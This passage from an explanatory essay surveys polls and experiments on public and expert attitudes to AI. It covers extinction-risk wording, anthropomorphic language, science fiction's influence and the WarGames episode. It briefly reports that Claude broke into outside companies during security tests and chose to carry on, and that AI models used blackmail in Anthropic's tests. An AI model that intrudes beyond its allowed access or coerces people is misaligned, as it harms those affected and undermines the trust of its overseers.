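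*Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) tested how familiar these ideas were in Britain before ChatGPT. The researchers surveyed 1,078 members of an online panel and weighted their answers to represent the UK population. Participants read one sentence about each hope and fear, said whether they had heard it before, and rated on ten-point scales how concerned or excited it made them and how likely it was to come true. The table counts only ratings in the top or bottom three points of each scale.

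| Hope or fear | Had heard of it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality (hope) | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity (fear) | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease (hope) | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence (fear) | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Gratification (hope) | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation (fear) | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance (hope) | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
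| Uprising (fear) | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

Two of the four supposed hopes worried more people than they excited. These were that AI might become the perfect friend, always ready to listen, and that it might provide smarter weapons. Slightly more people worried about being made obsolete than about an uprising, but the wording weakens this comparison. The sentence about obsolescence mentioned relationships and socialising as well as jobs, which Cave and colleagues call an oversight, so it gave people several things to worry about. The sentence about an uprising didn't mention one. Its wording was that AI "might enable computers to become more powerful than us", and someone could agree with that while thinking only of games such as chess.

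About 30% thought this likely and only 16% thought it unlikely, so more than half chose the middle of the scale or gave no rating. When Cave and colleagues asked people whether it would affect them personally in their lifetime, only 20% to 23% of each age group said yes.

Before reading any of these sentences, participants described AI as they would to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, 42% gave a plausible description of computers doing things that normally take thought, and 25% mentioned robots. Cave and colleagues worry that someone who pictures AI with a body will think of armed robots and overlook biased software. Nearly 8% expressed anxiety although the question hadn't asked how they felt, and 36 people wrote little more than "scary" or "creepy". These short answers express a feeling without giving a mechanism or forecast, as Slovic's work would lead one to expect from people judging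 something they can't calculate.

### What changes with the question

By late 2026, Americans had answered many polls about AI, and the results can seem contradictory. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys of about 1,300 to 3,500 adults each, conducted between March and October 2026. It includes only surveys that chose their participants at random, because online panels that anyone can join sometimes give absurd results. One such panel found that 20% of Americans under 30 thought the Holocaust was a myth, but the figure was 3% when the Pew Research Center asked a random sample the same question.

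In all five surveys, more people were negative about AI than positive, but the size of the gap depended heavily on the answers available. The Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 adults in June whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" made them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Of these, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% chose "equally". Quinnipiac University asked 1,397 adults in March whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives. This question had no middle answer, and 34% chose good and 55% chose harm. The share of Americans who take a positive view of AI could therefore be reported as a third or as about a tenth, depending on the survey cited. In Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*, the pattern was much like Pew's. Most Americans called AI's present effect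 on society mixed, 35% called it negative and 10% called it positive.

Questions about the speed of development give steadier results. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In that poll, 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 63% gave the same answer in February, even though Pew also offered "not sure" and 16% chose it. Few people who would otherwise say "too fast" therefore seem to choose "not sure" when it is offered. Eileen Yam, who directs this research at Pew, told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that up to about a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some AI questions. A YouGov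 (2026) poll in early May found a slightly higher figure for "too fast", 71%.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want AI development to slow down but not stop. In a September Quinnipiac poll that offered four options, 47% wanted AI companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Whether fear of AI is rising also depends on the measure, though news reports often describe it as surging. The Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) found that the share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, as ChatGPT became popular, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely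 to worry about AI ending humanity* found that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

These trends fit better with dread than with the idea that people fear AI mainly because it is unfamiliar. Pew's measure of concern didn't fall as chatbots went from a novelty to something half of American adults use, and using a chatbot every day gives people no control over what AI companies build next. Chapman University's annual survey did find that heavy users worry less, but this may be partly because worry keeps people from using AI. The pattern is American, however. In 34 of the 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults felt positive than negative about AI, according to *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026).

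### Possible, likely and important

Pollsters ask about human extinction in very different ways, and headlines often treat the answers as interchangeable. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of respondents were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) "that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival." Respondents could easily say they were concerned, because "could" and "potentially" both refer only to a possibility. Quinnipiac also published the results soon after widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents.

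A Politico poll in the same month found that most Americans think AI could destroy humanity, according to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) and Anadolu Agency's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), both from that week, appear to describe the same poll. In the Anadolu report, about two-thirds warned of a "moderate risk". People can see a moderate risk without being terrified of it, as they often do when they drive.

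Fewer people are worried when the wording is stronger. YouGov asked whether people were concerned that a technology *will* cause the end of the human race, and 41% were. This is lower than Quinnipiac's figure partly because of the word "will", and perhaps also because the question didn't mention AI. In the same survey, 83% were concerned about technology's effect on privacy and 76% about government surveillance.

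Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of those polled, 27% said AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of the voters said extinction was likely but did not include AI in their top two issues.

Someone who puts the chance of human extinction from AI at 5% can say without contradiction that it is unlikely and that it worries them a great deal, because concern depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as how probable it is. So answers about concern can't be used to measure how likely people think a disaster is, or vice versa.

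The small number who rank AI among their top issues is harder to explain. The question allowed only two answers, so a voter who can't pay the rent may choose prices and health care while still caring about AI. Jain's title suggests instead that people who left AI out don't care about it. Others may have left it out because they see nothing a politician could do about it, as many of the British respondents had felt. Or they may have agreed that extinction was likely without thinking much about it. The poll can't separate these explanations, but it does show that agreement with an alarming statement is a poor predictor of how people will vote.

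People also expect more harm to others than to themselves. In March the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 70% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Government Technology's *How many Americans are worried that AI will make their jobs obsolete?* (2026) reports that only 30% feared for their own jobs. Both figures had risen since April 2025, from 56% and 21%.

Chapman's survey comes closest to comparing AI with other worries, because it covers a long list of fears. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that in the spring 2026 survey, AI "harming the political process" came third, behind corrupt government officials and another world war, and AI "hurting the economy" came seventh. This was the first time fears of AI had reached the top ten.

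*Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that AI outranked both the serious illness and the death of a loved one. Chapman University's *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) ranks fears by the percentage of people who were "afraid or very afraid" of each thing, not by how strong the fears are. A mother who is afraid of what AI will do to elections and very afraid of her child dying counts once for each. Probably very few people would accept their child's death to prevent AI's effects on elections.

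The sudden entry of AI fears into the top ten may also be partly due to a change in the questions. Chapman University (2025) surveyed 1,015 adults, and its alphabetical list of fears had one entry under "Artificial Intelligence", the replacement of people in the workforce, which frightened 49.2%. The 2026 survey asked about AI's effects on politics, the economy, the environment and relationships as well as work. The two fears that reached the top ten were absent from that part of the earlier list, while the fear of AI replacing people at work ranked lower, in the top 25. Americans may well have become more afraid of AI, but the ranking alone doesn't establish it. The ranking also includes little fear of machines turning on people, as in The Terminator. The two highest AI fears concern politics and money, which people already worried about.

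### Losing control to whom?

About eight in ten American adults think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to an AP-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans agree. The phrase "human control" may be popular partly because it leaves open which humans should be in control. It can mean that nobody should build a machine that can resist being switched off, or that a few companies shouldn't decide how everyone else lives. Someone with only the first concern would be satisfied if a company had perfect control of a very powerful AI system, but this would frighten someone with the second.

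When Quinnipiac asked in September which concerned people more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. One would expect this result if many Americans think of AI as a neutral tool that becomes dangerous in the wrong hands. But people may also choose misuse because it seems nearer in time or because they know of examples. The question also forces a choice between the two, while real cases can involve both. When Claude broke into outside companies during security tests, people had set the task and made the configuration error, and the model chose to carry on.

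The British survey gives a better idea of what people mean because respondents could answer in their own words. In it, 62% disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. These people felt that control had already been lost, though not to machines. Some thought that technology advances whatever anyone does. Others said that nobody would ask them, and blamed companies, scientists or politicians who never listen. One wrote that governments were "too weak to reel in the maniacs creating Artificial Intelligence".

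Their complaint belongs to Slovic's dread dimension as much as the fear of a robot uprising does. People dread a hazard more when they haven't chosen it and when someone else gets the benefits. Distrust of the companies adds to the dread. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In its 2020 interviews, the FrameWorks Institute found a trust in these companies that would be unusual now. Support for independent safety standards, even if they slow development, reached 86%.

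The ambiguity matters to anyone who uses such polls to argue for a policy. A law against monopolies and a law requiring a reliable off switch would each address only one of these fears. Pollsters could find out which law people want by specifying in their questions who might lose control, and to whom.

### Where experts and the public part ways

AI experts are much more optimistic about AI than the public is. In *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Pew Research Center compared 5,410 American adults with 1,013 experts, whom it found through AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The survey also found that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned, compared with 11% of the public.

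Such a gap could arise because the public sees fewer benefits than experts do, sees greater risks, or agrees about both but cares more about the risks. Philipp Brauner and colleagues tried to distinguish these explanations in *Misalignments in AI Perception* (2024). They asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate how likely, risky and useful each of 71 short scenarios was, and how good or bad it would be overall. The scenarios covered subjects from health care and art to warfare.

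The experts did differ from the public on all three points: they saw more benefit, saw less risk, and thought the scenarios more likely to happen. Brauner and colleagues then estimated how much each group's ratings of risk and benefit contributed to its overall verdict. Risk counted about half as much as benefit for the public, and about a third as much for the experts. A member of the public and an expert could therefore expect the same benefit and risk from a scenario and still judge it differently. If both gave it three points for benefit and three for risk, the member of the public would arrive at a verdict of 1.5 (3 minus half of 3) and the expert at 2 (3 minus a third of 3).

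Better information might narrow the first two differences, but the third is partly a matter of values. People who expect to bear the risks while someone else earns the money have a reason to give risk more weight. Still, the public gave more weight to benefits than to risks, which suggests that it is not panicking.

The weights are less certain than the ratings because Brauner and colleagues inferred them from patterns in the answers and didn't ask participants how they weighed risk against benefit. If participants judged by a general feeling, as Finucane's students seem to have done, someone who liked a scenario may have rated its risk low for that reason. The calculation would then make that liking look like a careful weighing of risk and benefit.

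The choice of experts also affects the result. Both studies recruited people who mostly build or study AI. Their work may have made them more hopeful, or they may have chosen it because they were already hopeful. A panel of safety researchers would probably give quite different answers, as Field's survey suggests.

Similar shares of the public and the experts in Pew's 2025 comparison, 55% and 57%, wanted more control over how AI is used in their own lives. Majorities of both groups also worried more about the government regulating AI too little than too much.

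## Whether stories and wording cause these beliefs

Newspapers have long illustrated articles about AI with the Terminator, and many people assume that such films taught the public to fear AI. Emily Bender and other critics put more of the blame on phrases such as "the model thinks". Both explanations sound plausible because the public's ideas resemble the films and the phrases, but that resemblance could arise in several ways. Someone may fear AI because of a film, choose the film because they already fear AI, or have picked up both the fear and the interest in the film from the news. A survey experiment can test whether reading a single article changes people's beliefs, but researchers can't control which films people grow up watching.

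### Killer robots and helpful ones

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tried to get around this problem in *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018) by surveying Americans about fully autonomous weapons, or "killer robots", which would choose and attack targets without human direction. People who had seen more films about frightening armed machines were more opposed to such weapons, even after allowing for demographic differences. Young and Carpenter also reminded some participants of popular culture before asking for their opinions. Among those who knew the films well, the reminder strengthened the link between watching them and opposing the weapons.

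The experiment tested only the reminder, and it shows that thinking about films can affect what some people say a few minutes later. The link between watching the films and opposing the weapons is a correlation, and people who dislike the idea of armed machines may enjoy films that match their view.

*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), by Karim Nader and colleagues, used focus groups and an online survey. It found that Americans who thought entertainment depicts AI realistically were more likely to imagine AI as an emotional partner or an apocalyptic robot than as something that takes jobs or watches people. This is a correlation between two opinions, so it doesn't show that films shape beliefs, although it is often cited as evidence that they do. People who already expect a robot apocalypse are likely to find *The Terminator* realistic for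 that reason.

Other research suggests that fiction can make people more comfortable with robots. In *The Hollywood Robot Syndrome* (2016), Shyam Sundar and colleagues asked 379 older adults (average age 66) which robots they remembered from films and other media. Those who recalled more robots were less anxious about robots, and those who recalled human-like or sympathetic ones had more positive attitudes. These findings are also correlations, and part of the explanation may be that anxious people avoid films about robots.

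In a small field experiment, *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (2015), Martina Mara and Markus Appel randomly assigned people to read a short story about a human-like robot, a factual leaflet about it, or nothing before meeting the real robot. Those who had read the story found the robot less eerie. The experiment tested only one story and one meeting, so it provides little evidence about the effects of watching films over a lifetime, but it shows that fiction can reduce unease about a robot, at least briefly.

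These results are compatible. Young and Carpenter asked about weapons and counted films in which armed machines are terrifying, while Sundar and colleagues studied robots that might help older people at home and let participants recall any robot. Fiction has always included both frightening and helpful machines. The general claim that "science fiction makes people fear AI" leaves out which stories a person has seen and which machine they are judging.

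### The "anxiety rewatch"

Fear may also lead people to films. Hamilton (2026), in *'Terminator' Surges in Streaming Viewership as AI Panic Triggers 'Anxiety Rewatch' Trend*, argues that audiences are returning to old cautionary tales to cope with news about AI. The figures come from Parrot Analytics, which estimates how popular and profitable films and series are. According to The Express Tribune's *'The Terminator' sees streaming demand rise amid growing AI concerns* (2026), the original film rose from 20th to sixth among the most in-demand pre-2000 films in the United States between 2023 and 2026. Its 1991 sequel rose from 40th to second among classic films worldwide.

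The franchise has also earned nearly $300 million from streaming since 2020, compared with $132 million for *The Matrix* and $56 million for *Blade Runner*. Growth sped up in early 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT. These figures are estimates from a model, and the reports conflict on one of them. The Express Tribune gives $169 million as the franchise's total American streaming revenue by early 2026, but according to the subheading of Hamilton's article, the first film earned nearly that much in a single quarter. The Express Tribune's version fits the worldwide total much better.

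The rankings are better evidence than the revenue. Income from old films could rise because more people subscribe to streaming services, but that wouldn't move one old film past its competitors. Still, nobody asked the viewers why they were watching. Some may have been worried about AI, and others may have been curious or seen the film mentioned in an article about AI.

The films didn't change between 2023 and 2026, so something else must have renewed interest in them, and news about AI is a reasonable guess. If so, a survey taken today would find that people who watch *The Terminator* worry more about AI, even if the film had no effect on them. The same problem applies to any study that compares viewers with non-viewers at a single point in time.

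The timing of the change in American opinion also counts against the theory that films cause the fear. Concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, and the stories Americans know change too slowly to explain that. Those stories may still have affected how people interpreted the news about AI.

### Friendlier robots and calmer countries

If stories affect how much people fear AI, people should worry less in countries where fictional robots are friendlier. Japan is the usual example, because Astro Boy and Doraemon are as familiar there as the Terminator is in the United States.

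International polls seem at first to fit this prediction. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones in only three of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, including the United States. The Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta also rank near the top for worry, although positive feelings still prevail there. Gallup calls this the "Paradox of the Worried West". Ipsos found a similar division across 32 countries in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, while people in Europe and North America were more nervous.

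But the other two countries where negative feelings prevailed, Egypt and Palestine, aren't known for films about killer robots. Pablo Diego-Rosell, the Gallup scientist who wrote up the survey, suggested to Gault that people who already feel a lot of stress and worry may let those feelings affect how they judge AI. He added that the data can't separate the two.

South Korea, another country that rarely features in the argument about stories, had the lowest figure in an earlier survey. When the Pew Research Center polled 25 countries in 2025, only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in daily life, compared with half of Americans. South Koreans have watched plenty of Japanese cartoons, which might support the theory that stories shape these beliefs, but they have also watched plenty of Hollywood films, as have audiences in most of the countries that are positive about AI. The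 Terminator sequel came second in a worldwide ranking, so its audience extends well beyond the Western countries where people are worried.

Comparisons between countries are also less exact than they look. Axios' *Americans lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025) reports that 19% of Indians in the same Pew survey were mainly concerned, which put India near the bottom. In the 2026 Ipsos survey, 63% of Indians said that AI made them nervous. Differences between the surveys are a more likely explanation than a sudden rise in fear. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, whereas Ipsos asks about nervousness and excitement separately, so the same person can report both. Ipsos also describes its samples in countries such as India as more urban, educated and affluent than the population. Lau and Nugroho point out in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that a question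 which is clear and relevant in one country may confuse people in another.

### Whether Japan loves robots

Karl MacDorman and colleagues tested the stereotype about Japan in *Does Japan really have robot mania?* (2009), and their results don't support it. They compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese staff had much more experience with robots. The study also used an implicit test, which measures how quickly people sort words and pictures into pairs, on the theory that people are faster when they already associate the two ideas. Staff at both universities associated pleasant things more strongly with humans than with robots, and weapons more strongly with robots than with humans.

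MacDorman and colleagues concluded that Japan's many robots probably have more to do with its history, religion, economy and government policy than with affection for robots. Their participants were university staff, an unusual group, and psychologists dispute how well implicit tests reveal attitudes. But Christoph Bartneck and colleagues had found something similar two years earlier by giving an ordinary questionnaire to 467 people in seven countries. The Americans had the least negative attitudes towards robots, and the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests.

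Both studies are about robots and predate modern chatbots, so they can't show what Japanese people now think of AI. In several earlier editions of the Ipsos survey, Japan was among the least nervous countries. But Astro Boy is a robot, so if he were the reason, he should have made people fond of robots too.

### Wealth, trust and economic hopes

Wealth and familiarity with AI could also help explain why worry about AI varies between countries. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports that concern was especially widespread in the high-income countries among the 37 that Pew surveyed. People in richer countries have also heard more about AI. In the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, about half of adults in Japan, Germany, France and the United States had heard a lot about it, compared with 14% in India and 12% in Kenya. Some people in poorer countries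 may therefore be calm because they have not yet thought much about AI. But wealth can't be the whole explanation, because worry is low in South Korea, which is rich, and high in Egypt and Palestine, which are much poorer.

Trust in government is another possible explanation. People who expect their government to control AI have less reason to fear it. In the 2025 Pew survey, Indians were about twice as likely as Americans to trust their own country to regulate AI.

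A third possibility is that people in some countries have more to gain from AI. A chatbot that gives passable medical advice is more useful to someone who lives a day's journey from a doctor. Lippert finds that more people worldwide expect AI to destroy jobs than to create them, which counts against the simplest version of this idea, that people in calm countries expect AI to create jobs. But people can still hope for better schools or cheaper services while expecting fewer jobs.

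Gault's explanation, which is specific to the United States, is that Americans have spent months hearing company insiders warn that AI could end all life on Earth. This explanation also concerns news rather than fiction.

Nobody can separate these explanations with 37 countries, because rich countries also tend to have more AI companies, more coverage of AI and different politics. Even the effect of using AI is unclear. Frequent users tend to trust AI more and worry about it less, yet several rich countries with many daily users are among the most worried. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) describes both the general optimism and the high levels of worry in the West. Diego-Rosell told Gault that the biggest unanswered question is whether use leads to trust or trust leads to use. Stories may contribute to the differences between countries, but the international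 evidence gives no particular reason to think so.

### Changing the words and keeping the facts

Wording is easier to test than films, because a researcher can write two versions of the same article. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) did this in the most thorough experiment on the subject, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They took three published articles about large language models and three about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films on Netflix or products on Amazon. All six were explanatory and took no side for or against AI.

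The researchers then edited each article into two versions, keeping the facts the same. In the human-like version, AI systems carried out actions themselves and did things that people do, such as thinking and deciding. In the other version, people used the systems as tools, and the verbs were more mechanical. For example, where the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

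Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited Americans with no background in computer science through Prolific. Each participant answered questions about AI before and after reading one version of a seven- or eight-page text. Participants also took a short comprehension test after each article, and the researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right. Of the 815 people left, 718 had read one of the four neutral versions and 97 had read an openly alarming one.

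The questions covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people could lose control of AI, whether it will replace human workers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good or bad for society. The researchers calculated how far each participant's answers had moved, then compared the averages for the two versions. If one group moved by 0.3 points and the other by 0.2, the effect of human-like wording would be 0.1.

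A conventional significance test can't show that wording makes no difference, because a study may fail to find an effect simply by being too small. Hou and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

BF₀₁ = P(results | wording has no effect) / P(results | wording has an effect)

A value of 7 means that the results were seven times as probable if wording had no effect as if it had one. A value of 1 favours neither hypothesis. Following a common convention, the researchers counted values above 3 as moderate evidence of no effect, values below 1/3 as moderate evidence of an effect, and values in between as inconclusive. The table gives six of their 13 measures.

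| Question | Language models | Recommendation systems | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility of the AI system itself | 2.82 | 4.33 | 7.32 |
| Loss of human control | 1.94 | 4.88 | 7.14 |
| Whether AI will match human teachers | 0.63 | 3.76 | 1.78 |
| Replacement of human workers, overall | 3.28 | 8.76 | 9.17 |
| Effectiveness of safety testing | 3.08 | 6.09 | 7.96 |
| Effect on society | 6.64 | 5.32 | 8.21 |

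With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the question about teachers. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures and was inconclusive on six. No measure gave even moderate evidence that human-like wording changed people's views.

The evidence is limited because a Bayes factor depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues treated one-eighth of the scale, or half a point on a five-point scale, as a small but meaningful effect. When their appendix assumes an effect half that size, only two of the 13 measures for language models, and three for recommendation systems, still favour no effect, and the rest are inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence against an immediate shift of about half a point, but much weaker evidence against a shift of a tenth of a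 point.

### The question about losing control

The measure most relevant to the debate over AI risk is agreement with statements about losing control, and the result for language models was inconclusive. After adjusting for earlier answers, readers of the human-like version agreed with these statements more than other readers did, by about 0.12 points on a five-point scale. Critics of human-like language would expect a difference in this direction, but one this small could easily be due to chance.

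The researchers used different statements before and after the reading, to avoid repeating themselves. The first set included the mild claim that AI can influence people's opinions, and the second included the claim that people may be unable to turn off advanced AI. Fewer people will accept the second claim whatever they have just read. Average agreement fell in all five groups, including the one that read the alarming text, but this doesn't show that reading about AI made people less afraid. Comparisons between groups are still fair, because every group answered the same questions.

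An article's subject seems to have mattered more than its verbs. All the groups started with averages between 3.17 and 3.23. Afterwards, people who had read about language models averaged 2.88 or 2.81, depending on the version, and people who had read about recommendation systems averaged 2.44 or 2.49. This gap of about 0.4 points is more than three times the gap between the two wordings for language models. One of the articles on language models was about how little anyone understands them, which was also the claim in one of the later statements. Hou and colleagues didn't test the difference between subjects, so it is only suggestive.

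### An openly alarming text

The researchers gave the fifth group extracts from three articles about severe dangers, to check that seven or eight pages could change anyone's mind. The extracts came from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings, and Anthropic's account of tests in which AI models used blackmail.

This text had clear effects on two measures. Ratings of AI's effect on society fell by 0.40 points on a five-point scale, and the results were about 147,000 times as probable if the text had an effect as if it had none. Confidence in safety testing fell by 0.32 points, and the same ratio, called the Bayes factor, was about 37. The questions about testing differed before and after, but confidence rose slightly in the four neutral groups, so harder questions can't explain the fall.

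There was moderate evidence that the alarming text had no effect on how much responsibility people gave to users or developers, or on whether they expected AI to replace workers. The researchers' own test on loss of control was inconclusive, but it compared answers to the milder statements with answers to the stronger ones. Readers of the alarming text finished with an average of 3.07, higher than any of the neutral groups, so the text may well have made them more worried about control.

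Hou and colleagues conclude that people respond more to what a text claims than to its style. They are probably right, but the alarming articles also describe AI as something that acts and seeks power, and nobody wrote versions in mechanical language for comparison. Human-like wording could matter more in a frightening article than in a neutral one.

The experiment also included a writing task to see whether readers would begin to describe a chatbot in more human terms. The paper reports strong evidence that the alarming text had this effect, but the result is inconclusive by the paper's own cut-offs.

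### Trust in two invented products

An earlier experiment reached a similar result for trust. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), Nanna Inie and colleagues showed 954 people either human-like or mechanical descriptions of two fictitious AI systems and asked which they would be more likely to trust. Overall, the human-like wording didn't make people more trusting. Trust depended more on the kind of product combined with the kind of human-like language, such as whether a description presented the system as thinking or as communicating.

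Bender was one of the researchers, so a critic helped test her own concern and publish a result that gives it little support. The result doesn't refute her main objection, since a misleading description is still misleading even if it doesn't increase readers' trust in the product.

Hou and colleagues cite another experiment with a similar result, in which calling the AI in a car "trustworthy" or "reliable" made no overall difference to people's judgments. These studies make it unlikely that changing a few words has a large immediate effect on most readers.

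### Machines, tools and companions

A stronger change in presentation does affect how people see AI. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 Americans without technical knowledge to watch one of three videos or none. The videos were under five minutes long and had the same narrator and style. The "machine" video explained that language models predict the next word, the "tool" video gave tips for using them, and the "companion" video said that talking to one is like talking to "a close friend who truly cares about you".

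Participants then rated how capable language models are of 40 things, from remembering to feeling hungry, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 2.89 among people who had watched no video and 3.37 among those who had watched the companion video. The machine and tool videos, at 2.80 and 2.90, made no reliable difference. The companion video raised ratings of thinking, of emotional and moral capacities, and of bodily ones. But the average for bodily capacities such as hunger and pleasure was still only 2.00, so the video didn't persuade people that chatbots are alive.

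Part of the increase was almost inevitable, because the video had claimed some of these abilities outright. But ratings also rose for the 35 capacities it hadn't mentioned, from 2.66 to 3.05. Viewers apparently took a few claims about friendliness as evidence of a mind in general.

These findings are compatible with those of Hou and colleagues. The companion video made new claims about what language models are like, whereas the two versions of each article made the same claims in different words. Also, only Chen and colleagues asked about minds, and only Hou and colleagues asked about risk. Human-like verbs may therefore make readers see slightly more mind in a machine without immediately changing what they think about safety testing or jobs.

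It is also unclear whether the companion video would make people more or less afraid. It presents a machine that cares, which should reassure people. But a machine with more of a mind might also seem more independent, and independence was what people found threatening in the experiments by Pauketat and colleagues.

### A lifetime of exposure

All the experiments on wording measured what people thought shortly after reading a text or watching a video. People who blame films or language usually mean that hundreds of small impressions add up over years, which one-session experiments can't detect. In the study by Hou and colleagues, 89% of participants had already used a chatbot, and most had presumably heard for years that AI "thinks" and "learns". The experiment measured the effect of eight more pages of such language, which could be tiny even if the earlier exposure had a large effect.

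The communication researcher George Gerbner proposed in the 1970s that television works in this gradual way, and called the process cultivation. He found that people who watched a lot of television were more likely to see the world as violent and other people as untrustworthy. Later reviews of hundreds of such results found a typical correlation of about 0.1, so viewing accounts for about 1% of the differences between people in these beliefs. An effect of that size from robot films would be too small to notice in an individual but could still shift a national poll slightly. As with the studies of robot films, most of this evidence is correlational, so some of the 1% may come from fearful people staying at home and watching television.

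Researchers have occasionally been able to test the effects of long exposure to fiction more rigorously. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea used the fact that a Brazilian television network reached different parts of the country in different years. Its soap operas mostly showed small families. Women had fewer children in areas the network had reached than in comparable areas it had not. Given enough time, stories can evidently change even family size.

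No similar test exists for stories about AI, and one would be hard to find now because robot films reached most countries decades ago, at roughly the same time in every region. Researchers could instead ask the same people every few months what they watch and read and what they think of AI. If people who start watching more films about dangerous machines later become more worried, and worried people don't start watching more of them, that would be reasonable evidence that the films have an effect. To test wording, a news website could randomly assign regular readers to see either human-like or mechanical descriptions of AI for a year, which would measure the effect of repeated exposure. Events would interfere with both studies, since a single widely reported accident could change opinion more than a year of different wording.

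## How policymakers reason about machine minds

A president who sees a worrying film can order a study within days, so stories could influence policy even if they hardly change public opinion. The best evidence of this would be a decision that officials wouldn't have made without a particular story or image. Such evidence is scarce because officials rarely record where an idea came from and later have good reasons to say they followed expert advice.

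### Reagan and *WarGames*

In *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for unreleased video games dials into a military computer and starts what he takes to be a game of nuclear war. The computer then tries to launch real missiles. Ronald Reagan saw the film that June and retold the plot at a White House meeting a few days later. According to an extract from Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory* on the Barnes & Noble website, Reagan then asked General John Vessey, the country's most senior military officer, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. After 15 months of memos, studies and working groups, Reagan signed NSDD-145, which Cold War Daily's *NSDD-145* (2016) calls the first White House directive on hacking.

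Specialists had worried about this for years. In 1967, Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND, had warned that computers with many remote users would be hard to secure. When the screenwriters of *WarGames* asked him whether their plot was plausible, he told them it was. The film gave President Reagan a warning that he apparently hadn't heard from experts.

Officials and Congress decided how to respond, and the film played no part in their decisions. According to Kaplan (2016), the directive's main author was Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison to the National Security Agency (NSA) and a former analyst there. The directive put the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications, in charge of protecting computers across the country, including private ones. Jack Brooks, a Texas congressman, didn't want a spy agency to have that authority at home, and he persuaded Congress to pass a law overriding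 the directive.

The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that specialists generally keep solutions ready and wait for something to draw politicians' attention to a problem that fits them. Without the film, something else would probably have drawn their attention before long. Later in the summer of 1983, newspapers reported that a group of young hackers from Milwaukee had broken into a computer at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory.

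Kaplan wrote more than 30 years after the event, and others who tell the story, such as the Modern War Institute at West Point, rely on him. His account is still good evidence that a film can put a question on a president's agenda, but it does little to show that a folk model of machine minds influenced a decision. Reagan's directive addressed the danger in *WarGames* of a stranger getting into a military computer, but not the danger of a computer that treats a war as a game.

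### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

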